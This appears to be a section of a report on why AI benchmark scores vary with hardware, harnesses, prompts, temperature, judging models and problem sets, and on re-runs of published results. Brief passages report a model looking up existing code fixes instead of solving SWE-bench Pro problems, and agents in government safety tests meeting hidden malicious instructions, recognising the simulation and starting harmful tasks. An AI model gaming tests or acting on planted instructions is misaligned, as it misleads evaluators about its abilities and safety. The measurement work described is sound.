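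The extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways that a tighter limit rules out. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a statistical network. Some models begin by installing a large collection of data science packages, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they start on the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with the standard library and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore affects whether the test rewards using little memory or using heavy tools well, both of which are reasonable to measure.

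Anthropic repeated the experiment on its other models and found that the effect went in the same direction but varied in size. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. If the within-item variance was about 0.08, as in the worked example in the last section, the standard error of that gap is 0.8 points, so the gap alone is weak evidence. But the score rose at every step as memory increased, which makes a real but small effect more likely.

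Anthropic recommends that test authors publish two numbers for each task: the resources to reserve for it and the level of use at which to stop it. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on such tests until the configurations are known to match. Its staff have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they haven't measured this. A model developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which an independent evaluator can't easily do.

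The contents of the environment can affect scores more than its size. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, checked how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved problems in SWE-bench Pro, another test based on real software. In 63% of its successes, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the history of code changes and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor was testing a competitor, but it published a bigger drop for its own model, which makes a self-serving result less likely.

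### The first two joint testing exercises

Government institutes have also tested the same models together to see where their methods differ. The first attempt, in October and November 2024, involved the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the three ran Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models already solved almost perfectly. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering, but their scores still differed by more than 5 points.

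The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the discrepancy to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limit on that text's length. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams had not run the test carelessly, and they could not have found the fault from the scores alone.

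The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples and scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team scored 82.7 with no examples, but it asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The American prompt therefore differed from the British one in at least two ways, the request to reason and the detailed instructions, so the 9.4-point gap between their scores doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

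The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise. Small translation choices sometimes changed the task. In one item the English word "Hello" became "Helo" in Malay, and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word.

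Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different systems, to measure how the system running the model affects the results. Vij and colleagues give no figure for that effect among their methodological findings, but they report much more about scoring. A judging model graded every response, then human annotators graded them again. The model and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

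In the Japanese data, human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 responses to a set of risky prompts unacceptable. The judging model caught 41 of those and raised no false alarms, so it rated the model's behavior acceptable 90% of the time, compared with 80% by the human count. The Japanese team considers the judging model promising as a screening tool. That seems generous for a safety test, because missing half of the harmful responses is worse than raising an occasional false alarm. The annotators could also see the judging model's verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced their grades and made the disagreement look smaller than it was.

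### The cyber tests of July 2025

The third exercise, which dealt with agents, aimed mainly to improve testing methods and did not try to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on hacking and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

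The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking strand on two openly released models, which they labelled E and F. They used two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). In each task, an agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. The baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Bash commands and Python programs. The teams then varied one setting at a time and fitted a single statistical model to all the runs to separate the effects.

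The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. In the prompt experiment, for example, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench with the unmodified prompt. Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively.

**Temperature.** This was the only setting with a statistically significant effect, and only on Model E. Between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, its average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, although it made 2.4 times as many distinct tool calls. If it started near 65%, that is a fall of about 25 points. Model F barely changed. (The summary of key findings names Model F as the one that declined, but the detailed analysis repeatedly names Model E, so the summary has probably swapped them.)

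The likely explanation is two settings that nobody was varying. Model F ran with two further limits on its choice of tokens, which exclude unlikely tokens even at a high temperature, while Model E ran with neither. An evaluator who copied the temperature from a published protocol but overlooked these limits could get a very different result. But in the other strand of the joint exercise, the Korean institute tried eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 on a larger model and found no significant difference.

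**Prompts.** The teams compared the baseline prompt with two others, one with extra instructions to reason and one with step-by-step reasoning and a worked example. Neither helped. On Intercode, Model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with the first and 62.8% with the second. Model F's score fell to 55.6% and 50.8%, respectively.

The joint statistical analysis found no significant effect of the prompt, probably because it estimated one effect per prompt across both models and both benchmarks, and Cybench scores were too low to fall much. But the falls of 5.5 and 5.7 points are more than twice the standard error of the gap between two prompts. With 79 tasks and ten attempts at each, that standard error is at most 2.5 points, even with the highest possible within-item variance. An evaluator who read only the joint result might conclude that prompts are safe to change.

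**Removed tools.** In separate runs, the teams removed the Bash tool or the Python tool, though the instructions still mentioned it and the software stayed installed. Success rates fell slightly, with the largest drop for Model E without Bash. The agents usually worked around the missing tool, for example by running Bash commands from a Python program. These workarounds used many more tokens, with token use on Intercode rising 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F when the Python tool was removed.

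**Token limits.** Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. To study lower limits, the teams reviewed the finished attempts and counted only the successes reached within a smaller number of tokens. Model F passed 50% on Intercode with 125,000 tokens, and both models' gains had levelled off before 1 million. This method assumes that an agent works the same way under a low limit as under a high one, which may not hold if the harness shows the agent how many tokens it has left.

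Hitting the token limit was a poor sign that the limit was too low. Model E used up its tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but more tokens didn't help, because it was often repeating the same plan. Model F hit the limit in only 19% of its failures, because it tended to give up before reaching it.

**Attempts.** The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so Seah and colleagues saw little gain from running ten. Running only one would have been risky, however, because on 57% of the Intercode tasks Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. For Model E the share was 49%.

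**Virtual-machine bugs.** The teams studied this component by searching the Intercode records, not by varying it deliberately. They found signs of trouble in the virtual machines, such as missing files, timeouts and server errors, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed one task all ten times. It required a file from an internet address that the virtual machine couldn't reach, although a person with an ordinary browser could. In another task, 4 of 10 attempts failed because the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py".

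Many of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the percentages overstate the damage, but they do set an upper limit. If every affected attempt had succeeded, Model F's Intercode score in the prompt experiment would have risen by about 17 points and Model E's by about 4, enough to put Model F ahead. The true effect is almost certainly smaller, but the comparison between the two models is less certain than it looks from the scores.

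### The fraud and leakage tests of July 2025

In the second strand, led by Singapore, agents worked with simulated tools such as email and file storage. Some tasks asked for something harmful. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions, or left out information the agent needed to act safely. The strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with two models as agents and two more as judges.

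Few public tests of agent safety existed, so the institutes took tasks from seven of them and rewrote many of those tasks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The institutes turned chat questions into orders, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me", and replaced the web browser in other tasks with a set of tools. Some of the original tests used a language model to generate each tool's replies, which could differ from run to run, so the institutes wrote fixed tools by hand. Translators then adapted details, for example changing the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa to Airtel Money in the Hindi version.

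These changes made the runs more repeatable but introduced new failures. A simulated GitHub search didn't accept search terms that work on the real site, and agents kept using them. Some agents apparently recognised the simulation, and one invented personal data for a fake identity while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. Agents were unable to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

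Failures of this kind can make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that one agent resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but believes the agent couldn't use the translated tools well enough to carry out the instructions. If so, the test measured competence rather than safety. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improve.

Judging models disagreed with human annotators more often about agents than about conversations. The larger model disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. These rates aren't strictly comparable with those from the previous exercise, because the models and risks differed and the organisers now kept the judging models' verdicts off the main annotation sheet. The judging models were usually too lenient. In one typical disagreement, an agent began a harmful task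 and then paused to ask a question. Some judging models passed it because it hadn't finished the task, although human annotators had failed it for starting.

Averages understate the problem, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The Japanese team compared the grades for each type of task. On 25 leakage tasks with hidden instructions in English, human annotators passed one agent 84% of the time, while a judging model passed it 28%. On 25 harmless but incompletely specified tasks, the annotators passed the other agent 28% of the time, while the judging model passed it 72%.

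Human grading wasn't a consistent reference either. For what appear to be the same English runs, the Japanese chapter reports that the weaker agent passed seven of the 25 harmless tasks (28%), while the Australian chapter reports three (12%). Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass for ambiguous tasks before grading starts.

### Which components move scores most

The table ranks the components by the largest change that any of these experiments measured, in percentage points.

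| Component | Largest change | Where | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer (judging model or humans) | 56 | Leakage tasks, Seah and colleagues | Only 25 tasks |
| Temperature | About 25 | Intercode, Seah and colleagues | One model; estimated from a relative fall |
| Interface to the model | 23 | tau-bench, MiniMax | Company's own figure |
| Access to existing fixes | 21 | SWE-bench Pro, Cursor | Two restrictions together |
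| Harness | 15 | SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI | Several components together |
| Prompt | 9 | SQuAD2.0, Singapore AI Safety Institute | Teams also had separate software |
| Answer extraction and length limit | 6 | GSM8K, Singapore AI Safety Institute | Two corrections together |
| Memory and processors | 6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic | Strict limit against none |
| Token limit above 2.5 million | Almost none | Cybench, Seah and colleagues | Weak models |

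Tools and the provider are missing because removing a tool had a small effect that wasn't statistically significant, and the provider's effect varied too much between models to reduce to one number. Epoch AI calls the harness the biggest factor in evaluation results, then shortly afterward says the same of the provider. Both claims may be right, since the harness matters most on tests where the model uses tools, and GPQA Diamond needs hardly any harness.

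The order is only a rough guide, because the size of an effect depends on how far the experimenter moved the setting. Replacing human graders with a weak judging model, for example, is a far more drastic change than doubling a token limit that successful attempts seldom approached. The table also lists the largest effects, but several components had almost no effect in other experiments.

An outsider whose score doesn't match the published one can use these experiments to decide what to check first. The scorer is a good place to start because its effects are large and re-scoring stored outputs costs little. Next come the harness, the interface and the provider, and then whatever the environment lets the model access. The exact wording of a question is less likely to explain a 10-point gap on a current model.

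### Combinations and stronger models

Changing one component at a time shows only the effect it has when everything else stays at the baseline. In the hacking strand, Model E used an extra 604 million tokens on Intercode without the Python tool, or about 765,000 per attempt if it made ten attempts at each task. The limit of 2.5 million was high enough to allow this. With a limit of 200,000, the model would have lost few successes while it had all its tools, but removing Python as well could have sharply reduced its successes. An evaluator who tested the two changes separately would have judged both harmless.

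Temperature and the extra limits on token choice probably interact in the same way, as do memory limits and a model's habits in installing software. A full experiment would run every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With four components and three settings for each, changing one component at a time takes nine set-ups, while running every combination takes 81. Each set-up also needs enough repeated attempts to separate its effect from chance. The statistical analysis in the hacking strand included only one interaction, between the model and the temperature.

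The results may not carry over to stronger models either. Models E and F succeeded in roughly a tenth of their attempts on Cybench, so no change could lower their scores there by much, and a change that would have helped a more capable model might have done nothing for them. Effects could shrink or grow as models improve. Epoch AI finds that the harness matters more for weaker models. Access to existing fixes probably matters more for stronger models, because sealing the environment only hurts a model that could have found the fix.

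The finding on token limits is the easiest to misuse. Seah and colleagues saw no benefit beyond 2.5 million tokens, but in other tests by the British institute, scores were still rising at 100 million. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could understate what more capable models can do, and suggest trying several limits on a comparable model before each new evaluation. Their figure of 2.5 million is therefore a poor default for models released since their study.

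## Outside re-runs of published results, and what the reports leave out

An outsider who gets a different score from the one a company published has to infer the cause from the gap, usually without knowing the company's settings. The gaps are small in the most systematic comparison so far, but they were 10, 15 and 37 points in three well-known cases.

### Eight published GPQA scores

Epoch AI compared GPQA Diamond scores for eight companies' models with scores from its own runs. For each company, it used the best-performing model among those it had tested.

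| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

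The significance test could detect only large discrepancies. Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a company's figure had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Those standard errors include between-item variation, which cancels when both scores come from the same questions. With the within-item variance of 0.08 from the earlier example, the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points if the company ran the test once, and all eight gaps could easily be due to chance. If the company averaged sixteen runs, as Epoch AI usually does, the standard error is 0.7 points, and Llama 4 Maverick's gap is about four times that. Epoch AI doesn't give the number of runs behind each company's score, so readers can't tell from its table which case applies.

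The seven scores that companies published themselves were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven were higher. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that company scores run slightly high. Epoch AI notes that a company could raise its score by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer, but it found no evidence of this. The comparison is good evidence against inflation of 5 points or more on this test, but it can't rule out inflation of one or two points.

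### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's missing ten points

Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same release sixteen times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points.

Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. Even if Anthropic ran the test only once and the within-item variance were as high as possible, the standard error of the gap would be 3.7 points. With a more realistic variance of 0.08, a 10-point gap is nearly five standard errors. A difference in the questions is also unlikely to be the cause, because GPQA Diamond is a fixed list.

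Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings. It used the provider's default temperature, an empty system message and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. It says organisations often don't report their prompt and temperature, so it couldn't determine the exact source of the gap. In its later experiment, such changes moved gpt-oss's score by at most 6 points, but older models were more sensitive to prompts.

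Scoring may have contributed, because Epoch AI gives no credit unless the model writes its choice in exactly the required form. Three small models averaged 13% to 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they formatted their answers badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more capable and probably made fewer such mistakes. Epoch AI publishes the model's answers, so a reader can check by counting those that failed only on format.

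### o3 and the test its author didn't run

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that Epoch AI developed with expert mathematicians. Most rival models scored around 2% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%.

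Here the model developer ran the test without the test's author, which reverses the usual roles. Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had no part in OpenAI's runs, and it offers three possible reasons for the gap between the two results. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's figure came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290.

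The difference in problem sets probably can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later set contains the earlier one and the model solved none of the added problems, it would still score 45 out of 290, or about 16%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Even if the two sets had no problems in common and both were random draws from the same pool, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.7 points, a quarter of the observed gap.

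OpenAI's explanation, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, is that the released o3 was tuned for speed. Another test offers good support for this. ARC Prize, a non-profit that writes abstract puzzles for AI models, tested a preview of o3 in December at OpenAI's invitation and the released version in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 76% and 88% for the preview, depending on the computing allowance, and 41% and 53% for the released model at low and medium reasoning effort. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were different models, that the preview had more computing power, and that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The same organisation ran both ARC tests, so a different evaluator can't explain the fall.

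OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that this lower bound matches what Epoch AI found, and treats the match as a reason not to accuse the company of lying. That defence is fair but incomplete, because people who remembered only the 25% would have expected the released product to do much better than it did.

OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model than o3, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a Python tool. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that it scored 11% in Epoch AI's harness at the same effort. OpenAI also reported 28% on the hardest group of problems, close to its overall figure, while Epoch AI saw a steep fall from the easiest group to the harder ones when it ran o3-mini at medium effort. If OpenAI tested the same o3-mini that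 it released, differences in the harness, the computing allowance or the set of problems can produce a gap of this size without any change of model. They may also explain part of the gap for o3.

OpenAI also commissioned 300 of the test's problems, as Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, and has exclusive access to some of them. A company that holds a test's problems could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. There is no evidence in these accounts that OpenAI did so, and the other explanations are sufficient without it, but nobody outside the company can rule it out. Epoch AI also announced in June 2026, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that it had found errors in 42% of the problems, so neither the 25% nor the 10% is a reliable measure of what o3 could do.

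### One model and two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's third test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, with two harnesses. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second.

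The first harness, which ARC Prize calls Standard, works the same way for every company's models. The model can keep notes from one move to the next but loses everything it didn't write down. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for managing long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the record when it grows long.

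It is unusually clear that the harness caused the gap, because ARC Prize ran the same model on the same games with both harnesses. The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but ARC Prize tested both harnesses at all six levels. At the maximum level, the adapter scored 98.6% and the other harness 62.7%. With reasoning effort set to "none", they scored 96.7% and 35.2%. A larger budget can't explain the adapter's higher scores either, since it cost less at every level.

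Reasoning effort affected scores much more on the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than on the adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI had complained about this harness before Astra came out. After an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, OpenAI read through the model's attempts and described what it found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion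 with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI presents the two changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The company also recommends its own interface as the remedy, but ARC Prize's later results make the basic complaint hard to dismiss.

ARC Prize chose the plain harness for like-for-like comparisons, and because it believes a truly general AI should be able to manage with visible notes alone. It now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels, which works well for readers who check the labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* documents that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake itself. With the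 Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points rather than 92.

The three gaps have different causes:

| Possible cause | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond | o3 on FrontierMath | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Unlikely | Probably a large part | No |
| Harness or prompt | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Budget | Possible | Probable | No, the higher score cost less |
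| Item set | Unlikely | Part of the gap at most | No |
| Scorer | Possible | Unknown | No |
| Chance | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Only the Astra column has a firm answer, because the outsider ran both sides of the comparison. For the other two columns, one side is a published number with few details.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 published results into one database in *Evaluation Cards* to find out how often such details are missing. As of 4 June 2026, the database covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. English-language tests and the most advanced models are overrepresented.

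Software did most of the extraction. The results come through Every Eval Ever, a community collection that stores them in a common format. Converters translate the output of popular evaluation harnesses into that format, other programs copy scores from leaderboards, and contributors submit results directly. A second source, Auto-BenchmarkCards, uses a language model to write a structured description of each benchmark from its paper and online files, then checks the facts. Reuel and colleagues' software splits every record into single scores, matches different spellings of the same name so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as one model, and then flags empty fields.

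Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names by hand and found that the software had matched 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

The main finding is that 96.5% of 50,461 results lacked at least one basic field that an outsider needs for a re-run. Each result is a combination of one model, one benchmark and one metric. For an ordinary test, the basic fields are the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. The length limit was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. Tests of agents also need a description of the evaluation's plan and limits, and no agent result included either.

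Reporting the basic fields is a minimal standard, because they don't include the prompt, the hardware or the random seed (a number that determines a run's random choices). An outsider who knew the temperature and length limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still have had to guess Anthropic's prompt.

Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the model developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, both left most of the basic fields in their records empty. Developers filled in 0.0% and outsiders 16.6%, even though developers know the models best.

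Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results reported by only one party. Results that only the model developer had reported were most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and general tests (12.5%), and rare for safety tests (0.8%). Outside checks are therefore scarcest for agents, where the developer's choice of harness can change the score most.

Several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) their scores differed by more than 5%. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three sources.

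The 51.9% needs careful interpretation because Reuel and colleagues apply the same threshold to every test, whatever its size, and make no allowance for chance. If the threshold means 5 percentage points and the within-item variance is 0.08, two faithful single runs will differ by more than the threshold about 8% of the time on a 198-item test and 43% of the time on a 40-item test like Ledger. Chance can't explain a 14-point spread on MATH-500, but it may account for some of the smaller disagreements.

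Errors in matching could also create false disagreements. In the audit's most striking example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the software may have treated two different models as one. Splitting one benchmark into two hides real overlaps, which makes the 98.2% too high.

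The divergence rate also depends on the denominator. Among all the pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed a divergence on any metric, probably because most had no two scores on the same metric to compare. On MMLU-Pro, where 166 models had results from at least two organisations, six entries diverged. Some of that agreement may come from copied scores rather than repeated tests, because websites often republish results from elsewhere. Epoch AI's benchmarking site, for instance, combines its own runs with figures from official leaderboards.

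### What an empty field proves

An empty field means only that the database doesn't list the setting. The evaluator may still have recorded it, it may be public elsewhere, and the score may be correct.

A GPT-4o record in the audit, taken from a well-known set of tests called HELM, illustrates the difference. It lists the harness version and the provider as "unknown", but the software read only the file behind a public results table, and the missing values may be in another file. Epoch AI's method leaves a different kind of gap. It uses each provider's default temperature, so there may be no number to enter in the temperature field. Another evaluator can follow the same rule, but the re-run will be faithful only as long as the provider keeps the same default.

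The 0.0% for developers probably has a similar explanation, at least in part. Independent evaluators often use a standard harness whose output the converters can read. Developers tend to announce their scores in blog posts and long PDFs, where a setting may be in a footnote. An exact zero across 180 pairs looks more like a failure to capture a whole type of document than 180 separate omissions. Developers still bear some responsibility, since evaluators can't use a setting they can't find.

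In their audit, Reuel and colleagues checked 28 fields for each benchmark, covering its purpose, scoring, limitations and so on, and found that the median benchmark had only 3 of them (10.7%). This low median mostly reflects that nobody had yet generated an Auto-BenchmarkCards description for 424 of the 635 benchmarks, whatever their developers may have published. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%.

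A label such as "reported only by the developer" needs the same caution. The audit lists FrontierMath as a test for which GPT-5 had only OpenAI's own score. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself and gives priority to leading models, so the label may just mean that Epoch's result was missing from the database.

Even a filled field may contain an error, and two runs with the same temperature and length limit can still differ in everything else. Reuel and colleagues warn that companies might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when the score only measures documentation.

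### Templates for a report that others can repeat

Several groups have proposed standard reporting forms that cover different things. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and examines four older forms. Model Cards describe a model but don't link each claimed ability to a benchmark, prompt and metric. FactSheets describe a whole AI service, which may contain several models. Datasheets describe a dataset, and BenchmarkCards describe a test without giving any one model's results across tests.

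Dhar and colleagues propose a short form for each model, which lists the languages and types of input that somebody has tested and gives every score with its metric and prompting method. They tried it on three models. For OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they could fill in the metric and prompting method for all nine tests of ability. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the metric was missing for six of eleven tests. Both forms draw on what the developers had published, so a careful reader can recover much more from some developers' reports than you would expect from the audit's 0.0%.

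The two templates differ on the minimum a developer should report. The EvalCards form has a place for the prompting method but no dedicated place for the temperature or the length limit. Reuel and colleagues' audit includes those two settings as its basic fields but leaves out the prompt. A developer could therefore complete either template without meeting the other's requirements. An outsider trying to explain a 10-point gap would want all three settings, along with the harness, model version, number of runs and scoring rule.

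Publishing the code and the full record of each run avoids much of this form-filling, because the settings are already in the files. Epoch AI does this for most of its own tests, but *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that the public code may differ slightly from the exact version Epoch AI ran, which is stored internally. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI shows the model's attempts only on a few public problems, since publishing the rest would give the answers away. The evaluator there has to rely on a written protocol, and Epoch AI publishes its prompt, the Python packages available to the model, and the limit of one million tokens per problem.

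### Which results get a second run

Outsiders don't choose results to re-run at random, and their choices can push the comparison in either direction.

Epoch AI compared eight models, taking the best from each company, so it included Claude Opus 4.1 for Anthropic and left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its evidence that discrepancies are small therefore excludes the largest GPQA discrepancy it discusses, which was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies may also document and check their flagship results more carefully than their other results, and GPQA Diamond leaves little room for differences between harnesses.

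Famous discrepancies are biased in the opposite direction, toward large gaps. Journalists covered the o3 result because the gap was large, and they rarely write about a re-run that came within a point of the original. Three memorable cases are therefore weak evidence of how often large gaps occur.

Re-running only the tests with the most impressive scores would also make companies look worse than they are. Suppose a company runs a 198-item test once on each of ten equally good configurations of a model and publishes the highest score. With a within-item variance of 0.08, that score will be about 3 points above the model's true average. An outsider who repeats the winning configuration exactly will get a score about 3 points lower on average, even though the published score was genuine.

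Companies have more reason to investigate their own scores when they seem too low than when they seem too high. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because it was puzzled by a poor result, and it mentions that generic harnesses had caused surprisingly low scores before. Corrections prompted by surprisingly low scores will mostly raise scores, even if every correction is valid.

Selection can also happen within a single run. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. Counting the missing answers as failures would have lowered the score to about 30%. ARC Prize saw that earlier answers were more often correct and that weaker models tended to fail the tasks o3 left unanswered, so it kept the result off its leaderboard. An evaluator who reported only the completed tasks would have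 had a score within the preview's range of 76% to 88% and might have concluded that the model hadn't changed.

Re-running a random sample of published scores and reporting every result, including the unremarkable ones, would give a fairer estimate of how well the scores hold up. Cost is an obstacle for the larger tests, since ARC Prize's twelve configurations for Astra cost about $360,000. Evaluators also couldn't re-run scores for models that outsiders can't get. The o3 preview is one example, because OpenAI didn't offer the same computing allowance with the version it released.

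## Studies of replication with and without the original authors

An evaluator whose score is lower than the published one could ask the original testers for help. Nobody measured how much of the gap their answers would have closed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. Researchers in other areas have tried to measure the effect of such help by rebuilding machine-learning methods from papers, repeating psychology experiments and tracking a therapy after its developers handed it over.

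### Machine-learning papers whose authors answered questions

The largest count for machine learning comes from Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. Between 2012 and 2017, he tried to reproduce the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, by writing his own code without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted an attempt as a success if his code confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. He allowed some leeway on size, so a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a claimed 700-fold one. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

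That share may be too high for a typical paper of the period. Raff dropped a paper from the study if he looked at the authors' code before succeeding, which probably removed some failures. A sizable minority of the papers also described well-known algorithms that others had already rebuilt and explained in lecture notes. But he worked alone and wasn't an expert in every topic, so a team of specialists might have done better.

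Raff recorded 26 features of each attempt and found that ten were related to success. He succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses before training a model) and with papers that had more tables and fewer equations per page. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one. He refused to read any code the authors had released, so it is less surprising that releasing it made no significant difference.

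Readability was the strongest predictor, but Raff scored it by how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method. The score therefore partly reflects how the attempt went, so an evaluator couldn't use it to predict success beforehand.

Raff contacted authors about 50 papers, often to ask about unclear or missing details. He received replies about 26 papers and reproduced 22 of them (85%). Of the 24 papers whose authors did not reply, he reproduced one (4%).

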